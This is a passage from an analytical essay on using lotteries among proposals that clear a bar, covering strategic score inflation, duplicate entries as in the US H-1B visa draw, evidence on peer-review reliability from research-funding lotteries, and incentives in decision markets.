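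When the measurement is noisy enough, the result reverses, and rewarding the top performers produces more total effort. Valvassori Bolgè points out that this goes against the British Academy's case for its lottery, that assessors can't distinguish between proposals of similar quality. But the Academy presumably doesn't want applicants to spend as much time as possible on a £10,000 grant. A lottery that further weakens the incentive is an advantage for a funder that wants less effort.

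### Odds that rise gradually

A threshold lottery still rewards one kind of inflation, which is raising a score from below the threshold to above it. With one award and about ten passing proposals, a proposer just below the threshold would spend up to a tenth of the award's value to pass.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study how to remove this incentive. In one of their examples, candidates have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point uses up a third of the value of acceptance. If the institution sets a cut-off of 52, the candidates at 50 and 51 raise their scores to 52. Those at 49 don't, because gaining three points would use up the full value of acceptance. The institution therefore accepts exactly the qualified candidates, but with one candidate at each score, the two who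 raised theirs have together used up the value of one acceptance.

Now suppose the institution accepts a score of 49 with probability 1/3, a score of 50 with probability 2/3, and anything higher with certainty. No increase in score is worth more than the effort it takes, so nobody inflates. The institution makes two thirds of a mistake on average, a smaller loss than the effort wasted under the cut-off. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of assumptions about how much effort manipulation takes, the most efficient rule gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

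Such a rule is hard to keep. Once nobody inflates their score, the institution could select perfectly by accepting everyone who scores at least 50, and candidates who expect this will start inflating again. The rule works only if the institution commits to it in advance. Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to commit to seeing less information than to ignoring information the institution already has. A panel that records only pass or fail makes this kind of commitment.

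The same problem arises without a lottery when an institution decides how much weight to give a score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write a person's observed score as η + *m*βγ, where η is the score the person would have without gaming, γ is their ability to game, β is the institution's weight on the score, and *m* is how easy the score is to manipulate. A heavier weight therefore leads to more gaming. In their main example, where *m* is 1 and the two traits are unrelated and vary equally, the institution's average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from using the score too little, and the second is the error from the gaming that the weight causes.

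| How the institution sets the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody will game it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

If the institution set the weight at 0.59 and then re-estimated it from its own data, it would get 0.74, but it has to keep the weight at 0.59. Most of the improvement here comes from recognising that people game the score, and committing to a weight adds only a little. Commitment can add much more when the people who are best at gaming have the least to offer. In an extreme case, re-estimating does hardly better than ignoring the score, while the committed weight gets close to a perfect match. Hidden failures might be like this if the sponsors of bad proposals are the most willing to game the score.

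The result assumes that decisions vary linearly with the score, that gaming has no value of its own, and that people differ in how well they game. If they didn't differ, the institution could just subtract the inflation. Even so, the result supports making the chance of selection rise gradually with the score rather than jump at a cutoff, as in a clipped linear lottery with a ceiling.

### Ten entries out of nineteen

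The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of the pool, and some of the people who submit proposals to an institution's pool have a stake in the result.

Suppose the redevelopment plan is one of ten proposals on the pass list. Its sponsor submits nine near-copies that differ only in the street layout or the developer's name, and all nine pass. The list now has 19 entries, ten of them versions of the same plan. The plan's chance of adoption rises from 10 percent to 10/19, or about 53 percent, and each rival's chance falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

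Taylor's bound gives no warning of this:

| | 40 proposals | With nine copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the plan in a draw from the whole pool | 2.5% | 20.4% |
| Chance of the plan in the lottery above the bar | 10% | 52.6% |
| Multiple | 4 | 2.6 |

The copies have made the pool itself eight times as likely to produce the plan. Even so, the bound still holds, and the lottery looks safer than before if judged by the multiple, which has fallen.

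A rule that passes the top quarter of the pool would do worse. If the plan and its copies have the highest scores, they take most of the places from rivals, which gives the plan about an 82 percent chance of being drawn. A sponsor whose proposal ranks twelfth out of 40 could also add eight worthless proposals to the pool, which would expand the top quarter from 10 places to 12 and let the proposal in. A bar fixed at a score prevents this but doesn't stop sponsors from gaining by submitting copies.

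Top-ranked selection is less vulnerable to copying than a lottery. If the plan has the fifth-highest score, exact copies of it also rank below first place, so the city never adopts them. Copies help if the grades are noisy, because each one gets another chance at a lucky grade. The best of ten independent errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. But the luckiest copy still has to beat every rival, while in a lottery each copy that passes adds to the sponsor's chance. The draw reduces the risk from a hidden failure in the top-ranked plan but, if nobody limits entries, increases the risk from a failure anywhere else on the pass list.

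### Duplicate entries in the US visa lottery

The United States ran something close to an experiment on this. Employers who want to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas register them with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which draws lots when there are too many. Until 2024 it drew registrations, so a worker whom five employers had registered had five chances. USCIS's *FY 2024 H-1B Registration Update* gives the figures up to fiscal year 2024, and AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, has a copy of the table that includes 2025:

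| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For workers with more than one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |

In 2024, about 446,000 workers had registrations, according to SHRM's *USCIS Makes H-1B Selections for Fiscal 2025*. Since 350,103 of them had only one, the other 96,000 or so must have averaged 4.3 each. USCIS selected about a quarter of all registrations that year. If the draws were independent, a worker with one registration had a 25 percent chance of selection, compared with 68 percent for a worker with four. Some workers with multiple registrations probably had several genuine job offers, but a fourteenfold rise in three years is hard to explain that way.

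For 2025, USCIS switched to drawing workers, so that each had the same chance however many employers registered them. The American Immigration Council's *DHS Changes H-1B Registration Process to Give Noncitizens an Equal Chance* reports that the agency expected this to reduce gaming. Multiple registrations fell by 88 percent. The numbers of workers and employers barely changed, with workers at about 442,000 according to the law firm BAL. The average number of registrations per worker fell from 1.70 to 1.06, according to Constangy, another law firm. So registrations fell almost entirely because there were fewer per worker.

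The new rule may not explain the whole decline. Constangy's *USCIS overhaul of H-1B process results in far fewer multiple registrations* notes that USCIS also credited its criminal fraud investigations, which began before the change, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. But multiple registrations more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, so the threat of prosecution had evidently not been enough to deter them by then.

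The government has since replaced equal chances with a rule, in effect from 2026, that enters a worker on the highest of four official wage levels into the draw four times and one on the lowest level once. The score therefore matters again, because an employer can double a worker's entries by moving the job from the lowest level to the second, either by paying more or by describing the job differently. Fang, Ridder and Xie (2026), in *Improving on a Lottery*, observe that sharp thresholds encourage this kind of manipulation and that odds that change smoothly weaken the incentive. Wages are still harder to fake than registrations, since an employer has to pay them.

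### Bids that shift the average

Extra entries can also help bidders when there is no draw. Some Italian public-works auctions awarded the contract to the bid nearest a trimmed average of all bids, partly to protect against firms that bid too low and then can't finish the work. *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) showed that groups of firms entered bids together to shift the average towards one of their own bids.

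Suppose nine independent firms offer discounts that average 10 percent. A group enters nine bids at 14 percent and a tenth at 12 percent. The average of all 19 bids is then exactly 12 percent, so the group wins. Trimming the highest and lowest bids makes this harder, but a group can enter more bids. The group's ten entries are certain to win this auction, whereas they would win a lottery among the 19 bids 53 percent of the time. An institution that replaces its lottery with a rule such as "take the median proposal" would therefore still have to limit entries.

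### More applicants and cheaper applications

A lottery can also attract more applicants, each with a single honest entry. Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, model researchers who know how good their projects are and apply if their chance of winning justifies the effort. Researchers who value that effort at a tenth of the grant need at least a 10 percent chance. Weaker candidates stay away when evaluation is accurate because they know they will lose, but they apply when it is noisy because winning depends less on merit. In the model, more noise always means more applications for a fixed budget. A lottery should have a similar effect, and Adda and Ottaviani mention deliberate randomization as one way for a field to add noise.

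They tested the prediction at the European Research Council, which changed how it divides its budget among fields after 2014. They measured noise by how much reviewers disagreed over applications to Norway's research council. In fields where noise was one standard deviation higher, applications and budget share rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. Applicants might respond differently to an announced lottery, which they could find fairer or more off-putting than noisy reviewing.

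The British Academy has had about 500 more applicants a year since it adopted its lottery. That fits the model, but there was no comparison group, and more people might have applied because other funding had become scarcer or applications easier to write. Applications rose by about 70 percent. With a steady pass rate and the same number of awards, each passing application's chance of being funded would have fallen by about two fifths.

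More applicants are a problem only if they bring worse proposals. If newcomers are as good as the people who already applied, the share of failures in the pool stays the same and so does the expected harm. Newcomers also reduce the advantage of submitting copies. With 19 rivals on the pass list instead of nine, the redevelopment plan and its nine copies would have a 34 percent chance of being drawn instead of 53 percent. But in Adda and Ottaviani's model, the newcomers have lower merit, and sponsors of bad proposals may be especially attracted by a process in which nobody looks closely at proposals above the bar.

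AI makes applying even cheaper. Suppose one award goes by lot among identical applicants, and people keep applying until a chance at the award is worth no more than the cost of applying. If an application costs a fortieth of the award's value, 40 people will apply. If a language model halves that cost, 80 will. The applicants together spend the same amount, but the reviewers have twice as many applications to read.

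In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, limited each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year. Its notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, cited evidence that AI tools had allowed investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round, but noted that few people submit more than six in a year. The NIH also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed. That ban will be difficult to enforce if reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written text, but the NIH can enforce the limit by counting applications.

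The limit suits a funder that ranks applications and wants to protect its reviewers' time, but it would be far too high for a lottery. If one sponsor had six entries on the pass list and nine rivals had one each, that sponsor would have a 40 percent chance of winning.

AI may also weaken the bar itself. Gross and Bergstrom's contest separates good ideas from bad ones partly because a bad idea takes more work to write up convincingly. If a language model makes both equally easy to write up, clearing the bar is weaker evidence that the idea is good, and the institution has to rely on reviewers who can judge the idea separately from the writing.

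### Limits, fees and groups

Proposers can't be expected to limit their submissions on their own. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off. Each scientist gains by submitting more proposals, but if all do, they spend more time writing and reviewing for the same total amount of money. In a lottery, if all ten sponsors on the pass list submit ten versions each, every sponsor still has a 10 percent chance, but the panel has 100 proposals to read.

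The simplest remedy is to allow one entry per proposer, but this works only as well as the institution can tell proposers apart. A visa lottery is fairly easy to police because people have passports. But a developer can set up nine companies, and a professor can ask nine colleagues to put their names to variants of one project. The plan's chance then returns to 53 percent. To prevent this, the institution would need to ask who benefits from each proposal and treat entries with the same beneficiary as one.

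Alternatively, the institution can allow several entries but draw a proposer first and then one of that proposer's passing proposals. With ten proposers on the list, each has a 10 percent chance however many entries they have. This suits people with several different ideas better than a strict limit does. But it still rewards repeated attempts to pass. If each attempt independently has a 25 percent chance of passing, someone who submits ten will pass at least once 94 percent of the time. So the institution also has to limit how many entries it reviews, or use only the average grade of a proposer's entries.

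The German funding line draws lots before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links that design to a lower estimated economic cost. Reviewing only the winners of a draw saves work, but it also makes duplicate entries more attractive, because an entry doesn't have to be good to be drawn, so a limit on entries is even more necessary when the draw comes first.

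Charging for each entry is an imperfect way to deter multiple entries, because a fee high enough to deter a sponsor's second entry is nearly high enough to deter the first. With nine rivals on the list, the first entry is worth 10 percent of the award, and the second adds another 8 percent. If the fee is only 1 percent of the award's value, the sponsor does best by submitting 21 entries, which gives a 70 percent chance of winning. The institution could make the first entry free and charge heavily for the rest, but it would then have to identify proposers again. Fees also favour sponsors who expect large private profits and who may have the most to hide.

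An institution can group near-copies without knowing who submitted them. It gives each group one chance in the lottery, then draws one proposal from the winning group. Software can find proposals with similar wording, but a language model can easily rewrite the same plan in ten different ways. Proposals belong in the same group if they would fail for the same reason. Ten plans for ten different districts might share no text and still all drive out poor residents, but an institution that knew to look for this would not need the lottery.

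Rivals can also use grouping against honest proposers. A rival might submit nine near-copies of someone else's good proposal, each with a small change that benefits the rival. The group still has a 10 percent chance, but the original now has only 1 percent. A rule that the earliest version represents the group would prevent this, but it would make proposers race to submit first.

### A reference pool fixed in advance

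These remedies all try to repair a pool that proposers control. The institution could instead set part of the odds before it sees any entries. A city might set up ten policy areas, such as housing, transport and schools, and give each a 10 percent chance. It would draw an area first, then a proposal from those in the area that cleared the bar. If the redevelopment plan has four rivals in housing, its chance is 2 percent with one entry and about 7 percent with ten, and no number of copies could raise it above 10 percent. The sponsor could gain more by also describing the plan as a transport scheme, so the city would have to assign proposals to areas itself.

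The city also needs a rule for areas where no proposal passes. If it draws again whenever it lands on one, and only five areas have passing proposals, each of those five has a 20 percent chance of being drawn. To keep the 10 percent limit, the city would have to adopt nothing when it draws an area with no passing proposals.

Fang and colleagues start from a similar idea. Their planner has a benchmark lottery, such as an existing draw or a set of official priorities, and may shift its odds towards options with better expected results. A penalty discourages large departures from the benchmark. If the planner can choose any odds, the best rule multiplies each option's benchmark probability by exp(*b*/λ), where *b* is the option's expected benefit and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the best and worst options differ in expected benefit by at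 most *R*, no option's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(*R*/λ). Setting λ to about 0.72 × *R* limits that factor to four, the same multiple as in the lottery among ten. Submitting copies can't change the benchmark, because it doesn't depend on the number of entries.

Fang and colleagues take the benchmark as given, but a city would have to choose one. It could use the mix of proposals from the years before it announced a lottery, when nobody had a reason to submit copies. That mix would reflect whatever biases the old system had, and an area with no past proposals would have a probability of zero, as under Taylor's cap. The city could reserve a small share, say 5 percent, for new kinds of proposal. Sponsors with something to hide would then have a reason to present their plans as new, but together they could win at most 5 percent of the time that way.

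## What trials of research lotteries have measured

How much an institution loses by drawing lots among acceptable proposals depends on how closely its panel's ranking follows their true value. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary peer review. Research lotteries have produced much less evidence, nearly all of it about who wins and how much work the process takes.

### How far reviewers agree

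Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the NIH's review process and compared 43 reviewers' grades and critiques of 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality, and an application's result seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reported that individual reviewers were consistent but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. A funder can correct for some of these differences, as the Swiss foundation does when it adjusts for strict and generous panel members.

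Discussion can produce agreement within a review panel without producing agreement between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, but between panels it was −0.05 after discussion. Two panels can therefore discuss the same applications and each agree on a different one.

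Reviewers agree more at some funders. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who graded applications to a large European Union scheme. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. Each correlation is the share of the variance in proposals' average grades that comes from differences between proposals.

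These figures allow a rough estimate of how much quality a draw sacrifices. The earlier estimates for 40 proposals assumed that scores are half signal and half error, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Across the full range of correlations, from 0.18 to 0.55, choosing by lottery among the top ten of 40 proposals instead of adopting the top one would lower quality by about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations on average. Quality here means the judgment of a very large panel, which may differ from a proposal's true value.

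In *Why do reviewers disagree*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) searched 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for causes of disagreement, including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. They found several statistically significant associations, but most were small. A funder probably can't eliminate disagreement just by choosing its reviewers differently.

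Panels are much better at rejecting than at ranking. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) describes an analysis of 2,705 applications to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. The researchers simulated other panels by resampling the real grades. For example, resampling grades of 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 9 might give 3, 4, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 9, which raises the average from 5.14 to 5.57. In these simulations, 61 percent of applications never reached the funding line, 9 percent always did, and 29 percent sometimes did.

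*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar imbalance. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application was fundable in 81 to 82 percent of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33 to 35 percent for the top-scoring ones. Chance agreement may explain some of that gap, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one. Still, both results favour a fairly low bar, because removing only clearly weak proposals relies on the judgements that reviewers make most consistently.

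In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) cites a competition in which even the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cut-off between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which two reviewers had graded it.

All of these studies measure noise, not the errors that reviewers share. Avin compares shared errors to measuring with rulers that all have the same wrong markings.

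### Whether grades predict results

The largest data set on results covers more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises the original analysis, which found that grants graded one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-up patents.

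Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), objected that many of these grants had grades too poor to win funding today. The NIH expresses grades as percentiles, with 0 the best, and now seldom funds anything worse than 20. They therefore re-analysed only the 102,740 grants graded 20 or better. Among these, the grade accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. When they compared a grant from the more-cited half with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better grade only 54 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Grants graded 2 or better did earn significantly more citations than the rest, but between 3 and 20 the grade was nearly useless for predicting citations. They suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20 percent of applications and the NIH could draw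 lots among them.

The 1 percent figure understates the ranking's value. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall fitted a trend line on which each percentile point corresponded to a difference of 9.6 citations. In a pool of 40, the first-ranked proposal is about 11 percentile points above the average of the top ten, so the trend implies a difference of about 105 citations. For comparison, half of the grants earned fewer than 128. Results vary so widely that the grade explains little about any single grant, but a funder making hundreds of awards would notice a difference of that size in its averages.

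The true difference is probably smaller, because the researchers couldn't adjust for the year of the award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and later grants needed better grades to win, so some of the trend may come from the award year alone.

Their data also include the closest measure of how often the top-ranked grants fail. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 334, or 17 percent, produced no citations. In the earlier estimate for research grants, a lottery among ten applications did better than choosing the top-ranked one if the top one was worthless more than 20 percent of the time and the others were sound. A 17 percent failure rate would therefore be nearly enough to favor a lottery if lower-ranked grants hardly ever failed.

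Fang, Bowen and Casadevall don't give the share of uncited grants at other percentiles, but the original analysis found no discernible link between a funded grant's score and how many of its papers ranked in the bottom fifth by citations. Ordinary failures therefore appear to be spread across the range of funded scores. If so, a draw avoids none of them.

Nearly all of this research is limited because funders see results only for what they fund. Clancy's *What does peer review know* describes a way around this in economics, where authors usually post drafts before a journal accepts them. Among about 30,000 submissions to four leading journals, including rejected papers, better reviews went with more citations. Wang describes how the 2009 US stimulus briefly relaxed the funding cut-off at the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, which then funded 165 grants it would otherwise have rejected.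 These showed no clear difference in citations per dollar from the 458 that had met the cut-off. The ranking therefore carries some information, but not much near a cut-off.

### Results from New Zealand, Britain and Germany

A lottery makes a clean experiment possible, because chance alone separates the winners from the losers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used New Zealand's Explorer Grants in this way. They followed 88 researchers whose proposals had reached the draw, for an average of 3.8 years:

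| Outcome | Winners' rate divided by losers' rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimates are close to 1, but the intervals are so wide that the grants could have reduced publications by a third or raised them by almost two fifths.

This experiment measures the effect of receiving a grant. It can't show whether the council would have done better by funding its panel's favourites than by drawing lots, because everyone in it had passed the panel and entered a draw. The Explorer panels vote only yes or no, so there is no ranking to compare with the draw. Researchers' total output was much the same whether or not their project received a grant, which suggests that total output is a poor sign of whether one project failed.

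The British Academy has reported mainly on who wins. In the first two rounds after the change, applicants from ethnic minorities received 27 percent of awards, up from 18 percent under the old scheme, according to Times Higher Education. Winners came from 93 institutions, some of them on the list for the first time. The draw gives every entrant the same chance, so the rise must come from who applied, who passed the threshold, or the removal of a disadvantage that the old ranking had imposed on people above the threshold. The share of awards alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and more people had applied. Simon Swain, an Academy vice-president, cautioned that lasting trends were not "a given". None of these figures measure the quality of the funded research.

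The most detailed numbers come from Germany's Freiraum programme, which funds new ideas in university teaching. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* covers its 2024 round. Applicants submitted 6,033 outlines of at most 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible ones. The winners could then write full proposals. 461 did, and 152 of them received funding after peer review.

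Women's share of applicants rose from 40.8 percent in 2022, before the lottery, to 45.1 percent in 2024, and their share of awards rose from 38.0 to 47.4 percent. The increase in awards is weak evidence of an effect from the lottery, because it is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.043). The 2022 round was also an unusual baseline, because the foundation took the first 600 proposals to arrive, which favours people who can write one at short notice.

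The researchers estimated that the 2024 process cost €4.19 million in total, compared with €13.13 million if everyone interested had gone straight to a full proposal, for a reported saving of 68 percent. The €13.13 million figure is hypothetical and depends on what applicants said they would have done, in a survey that 15.6 percent of them answered.

Most of the time saved is the applicants'. A full proposal took the applicant and collaborators an average of 72 hours, while a review took 1.9 hours. With three reviews each, the 461 full proposals needed about 2,600 hours of reviewing. But the 1,500-character outlines used as lottery entries took almost 11 hours each, so all 6,033 would have taken about 65,000 hours, roughly twice as long as writing the full proposals.

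A threshold lottery saves reviewers less time, because they still have to read every application and skip only the final ranking. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding*, recommend measuring deliberation time, an objective measure that funders have already used successfully, though they suspect the public may not find it important.

Freiraum may also be a better safeguard than its designers intended. Each eligible outline had an 8.6 percent chance of reaching the reviewers, so no project could have a higher chance of funding than that, however good its full proposal would have been. That limit is about 3.3 times the chance each outline would have had if all 152 winners had been drawn from the 5,792 outlines. The multiple was the same under the Swiss method for project grants, but there the top-ranked proposals were certain to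 be funded. Nobody has checked whether Freiraum avoids failures. The researchers weren't allowed to assess the proposals' text, and reviewers rated quality at 46 on a scale from 0 (worse than expected) to 100 (better than expected).

### Runners-up, lotteries and golden tickets

None of these schemes compared a ranking with a lottery on the same pool. Wang did so with papers submitted to the ICLR conference, where the scores and later citations of rejected papers are public. He was interested in golden tickets, which let one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each of its reviewers such a vote since 2017.

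His sample was 10,625 papers that the conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. He asked which of them a funder should pick if it had extra places equal to 10 percent of the year's accepted papers, and measured success by a paper's citation percentile among that year's submissions after two years. To imitate a golden ticket, he ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the panel's average and the number of reviewers. He compared each rule with a draw from all the rejected papers:

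| Rule for picking rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement (variance) | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually keen reviewer | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Continuing down the ranking therefore beat the imitation golden ticket by 7.75 points. Wang also checked this by matching pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance line. Across 698 pairs, having such a reviewer made a difference of 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

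The first row matters most for a lottery. The ranking contains useful information even among papers that the conference rejected, but the gain of 6.63 points is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. With a tenth as many places, the gain was 10.69 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. A funder's lottery would probably lose less than this, because it draws only from proposals judged acceptable, while Wang's lottery draws from every eligible rejected paper.

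Wang's evidence is limited because he could find citation records for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers, and he had only scores, not real golden tickets. A reviewer with a single ticket to use might know something that the score doesn't include. The outcome is also an average, and Wang warns that "a null on the mean is not a null on the tail", meaning that an average could miss an effect on rare breakthroughs. It could also miss an effect on rare disasters, since a paper with a dangerous error counts the same as any other paper with the same number of citations.

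A golden ticket weakens the safeguard because it guarantees adoption of a proposal that one reviewer strongly favors. The sponsor of a proposal with a hidden failure then has to deceive only one person.

### Letting unusual ideas in or keeping them out

Funders and Taylor want nearly opposite things from a random draw. The Volkswagen Foundation introduced its lottery to support "exceptionally daring new ideas", according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* (2020). New Zealand's Explorer Grants had a similar aim. Taylor wanted to stop an AI system from choosing strange, extreme actions that happen to score well.

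The same lottery can do either, depending on how the score treats unusual proposals. Suppose a pool of 40 contains four of them, the institution adopts one proposal, and ten clear the bar. The chance of adopting an unusual one is then:

| Ranks of the four unusual proposals | Top-ranked selection | Lottery among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 4th | 100% | 40% |
| 7th to 10th | 0 | 40% |
| Below the bar | 0 | 0 |

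A lottery keeps out most unusual proposals if they tend to score high, but gives them a chance of funding if their scores are slightly too low. If their scores are far too low, the lottery changes nothing, and a funder that wants them has to lower the minimum score for entry.

A lottery also lacks part of what makes a quantilizer cautious. When a quantilizer's base distribution is human behaviour, an action that people almost never take starts with a tiny probability. In a lottery, every proposal in the pool has the same chance of winning, however strange it is. The only reason unusual proposals as a group are unlikely to win is that there are few of them.

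The evidence on research panels mostly fits the second and third rows. Reviewers give lower grades to work further from their own knowledge. Avin reports that this distance lowers the grades without making them more uncertain, so adding reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help. Wang cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative work. He also cites evidence that NIH panels penalize researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant.

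The original analysis of the NIH grants, however, suggests that panels did not consistently place the most important projects near the bottom of the funded list. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22 percent fewer papers in the top 0.1 percent by citations, a steeper drop than for citations overall. But the analysis covers only funded projects, and the most unusual ones may not have been funded.

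Reviewer disagreement isn't a good proxy for novelty either. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations* examined 227 funded applications and, according to Wang, found no link between disagreement and citations. As with the NIH grants, the sample excluded applications that missed out on funding because their reviewers were too divided.

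So far there are more opinions than results on whether lotteries encourage riskier research. In a Volkswagen Foundation survey, 80 percent of respondents saw more opportunities for high-risk research. In late 2020 it was too early to tell whether the foundation's lottery had led to more breakthroughs.

If panels do mark down unusual work, a research lottery that achieves its funder's aim will fund more unusual projects than top-ranked selection would, including more that fail. That may be worthwhile when the worst outcome is usually a wasted grant. The lottery's success is poor evidence for a city that fears its highest-scored policy, because the city's problem is the one in the first row of the table.

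### How often top-scored proposals fail badly

None of these trials measured how often top-scored proposals fail badly compared with others on the pass list, which an institution would need to know before using a lottery as a safeguard. Funders haven't yet settled on a standard set of outcomes for lottery experiments. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which helps funders run trials, is still developing one, according to its *AFIRE* programme page.

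Stafford and colleagues calculate what a proper trial would require, using a British health research programme as an example. They assume the funder wants to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in patient benefit between grants awarded by lot and grants chosen by committee. For a 90 percent chance of detecting it, the trial needs 132 funded projects in each group. If 20 percent of applications are funded, the trial needs 1,320 applications. With 180 suitable applications a year, allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the results would arrive around year 17.

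Even this trial wouldn't resolve the question about hidden failures, because it randomizes only applications that are neither clearly fundable nor clearly unfundable, which excludes the top-scored ones.

A trial that did include them would have to be larger, because bad failures are rare. The table applies the same statistical standard to failure rates, with equal numbers of top-scored and other passing grants, and with 36 grants a year as in the British example:

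| Failure rate of top-scored grants | Failure rate of other passers | Grants needed | Years to award them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 10% | 992 | 28 |
| 10% | 5% | 1,156 | 32 |
| 2% | 1% | 6,200 | 172 |

An ordinary threshold lottery would take even longer. If the top-scored proposals make up a tenth of the pass list, they win only about a tenth of the grants, and the comparison in the second row would then take about 4,000 grants instead of 1,156. The funder would also have to grade the proposals and hide the grades from whoever runs the draw.

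Stafford and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, "shadow" experiments, in which the funder makes its decisions as usual and simulates the lottery alongside them. These can measure outcomes known before any project starts, such as the diversity of the winners or the time a panel takes, but not how an unfunded project would have turned out.

A funder can compare failure rates without a lottery. If it funds everything down to the 20th percentile, it already sees how both its top-scored proposals and the merely good ones turn out. The NIH data include 1,987 grants at percentile zero and about 100,000 others at the 20th percentile or better, which is almost enough to distinguish a failure rate of 2 percent from one of 1 percent.

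Those data don't include a measure of serious failure. Citation counts can't serve as one, because a harmless dead end may have no citations, while a notorious error can collect hundreds from people correcting it. Someone would have to link the grades to records of retractions, findings of misconduct or injuries to patients in trials. Such records have had at least 18 years to accumulate for grants awarded between 1980 and 2008.

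## Drawing among policies in a decision market

Unlike reviewers on a grants panel, who earn the same whichever proposal wins, traders in a decision market place bets that count only if the city adopts the plan they bet on. Replacing top-ranked selection with a lottery therefore changes what traders can earn from an honest forecast, which changes the proxy scores.

Suppose the city opens a market for each of its 40 plans. A contract on a plan pays $1 for every $1,000 of the city's mean income in ten years if the city adopts that plan. Otherwise the buyer gets the purchase price back. A price of $41 is then a forecast of $41,000. At a published closing time, the city puts every plan with a price of at least $41 on the pass list and draws one plan from the list by lot. Ten plans pass, and the redevelopment plan has the highest price, $42.80.

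### Paying for honest forecasts

In the usual form of futarchy, the city adopts the plan with the highest price, which can make dishonest trading profitable. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. Market prices imply a 60 percent chance that developer A would finish a project on time and an 80 percent chance that developer B would. An expert believes the chances are 70 and 80 percent. Raising A's price to 70 earns the expert nothing, because the manager then hires B and all bets on A are void. But if the expert also pushes B's price below 70, the manager hires A. The false bets on B are then void, and the expert profits on A.

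According to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, this trick works only if bets on rejected options are void and prices determine which options are rejected. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every trader if the market always picks the top option. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites their work as an example of why making real decisions with anything like a prediction market is generally hard.

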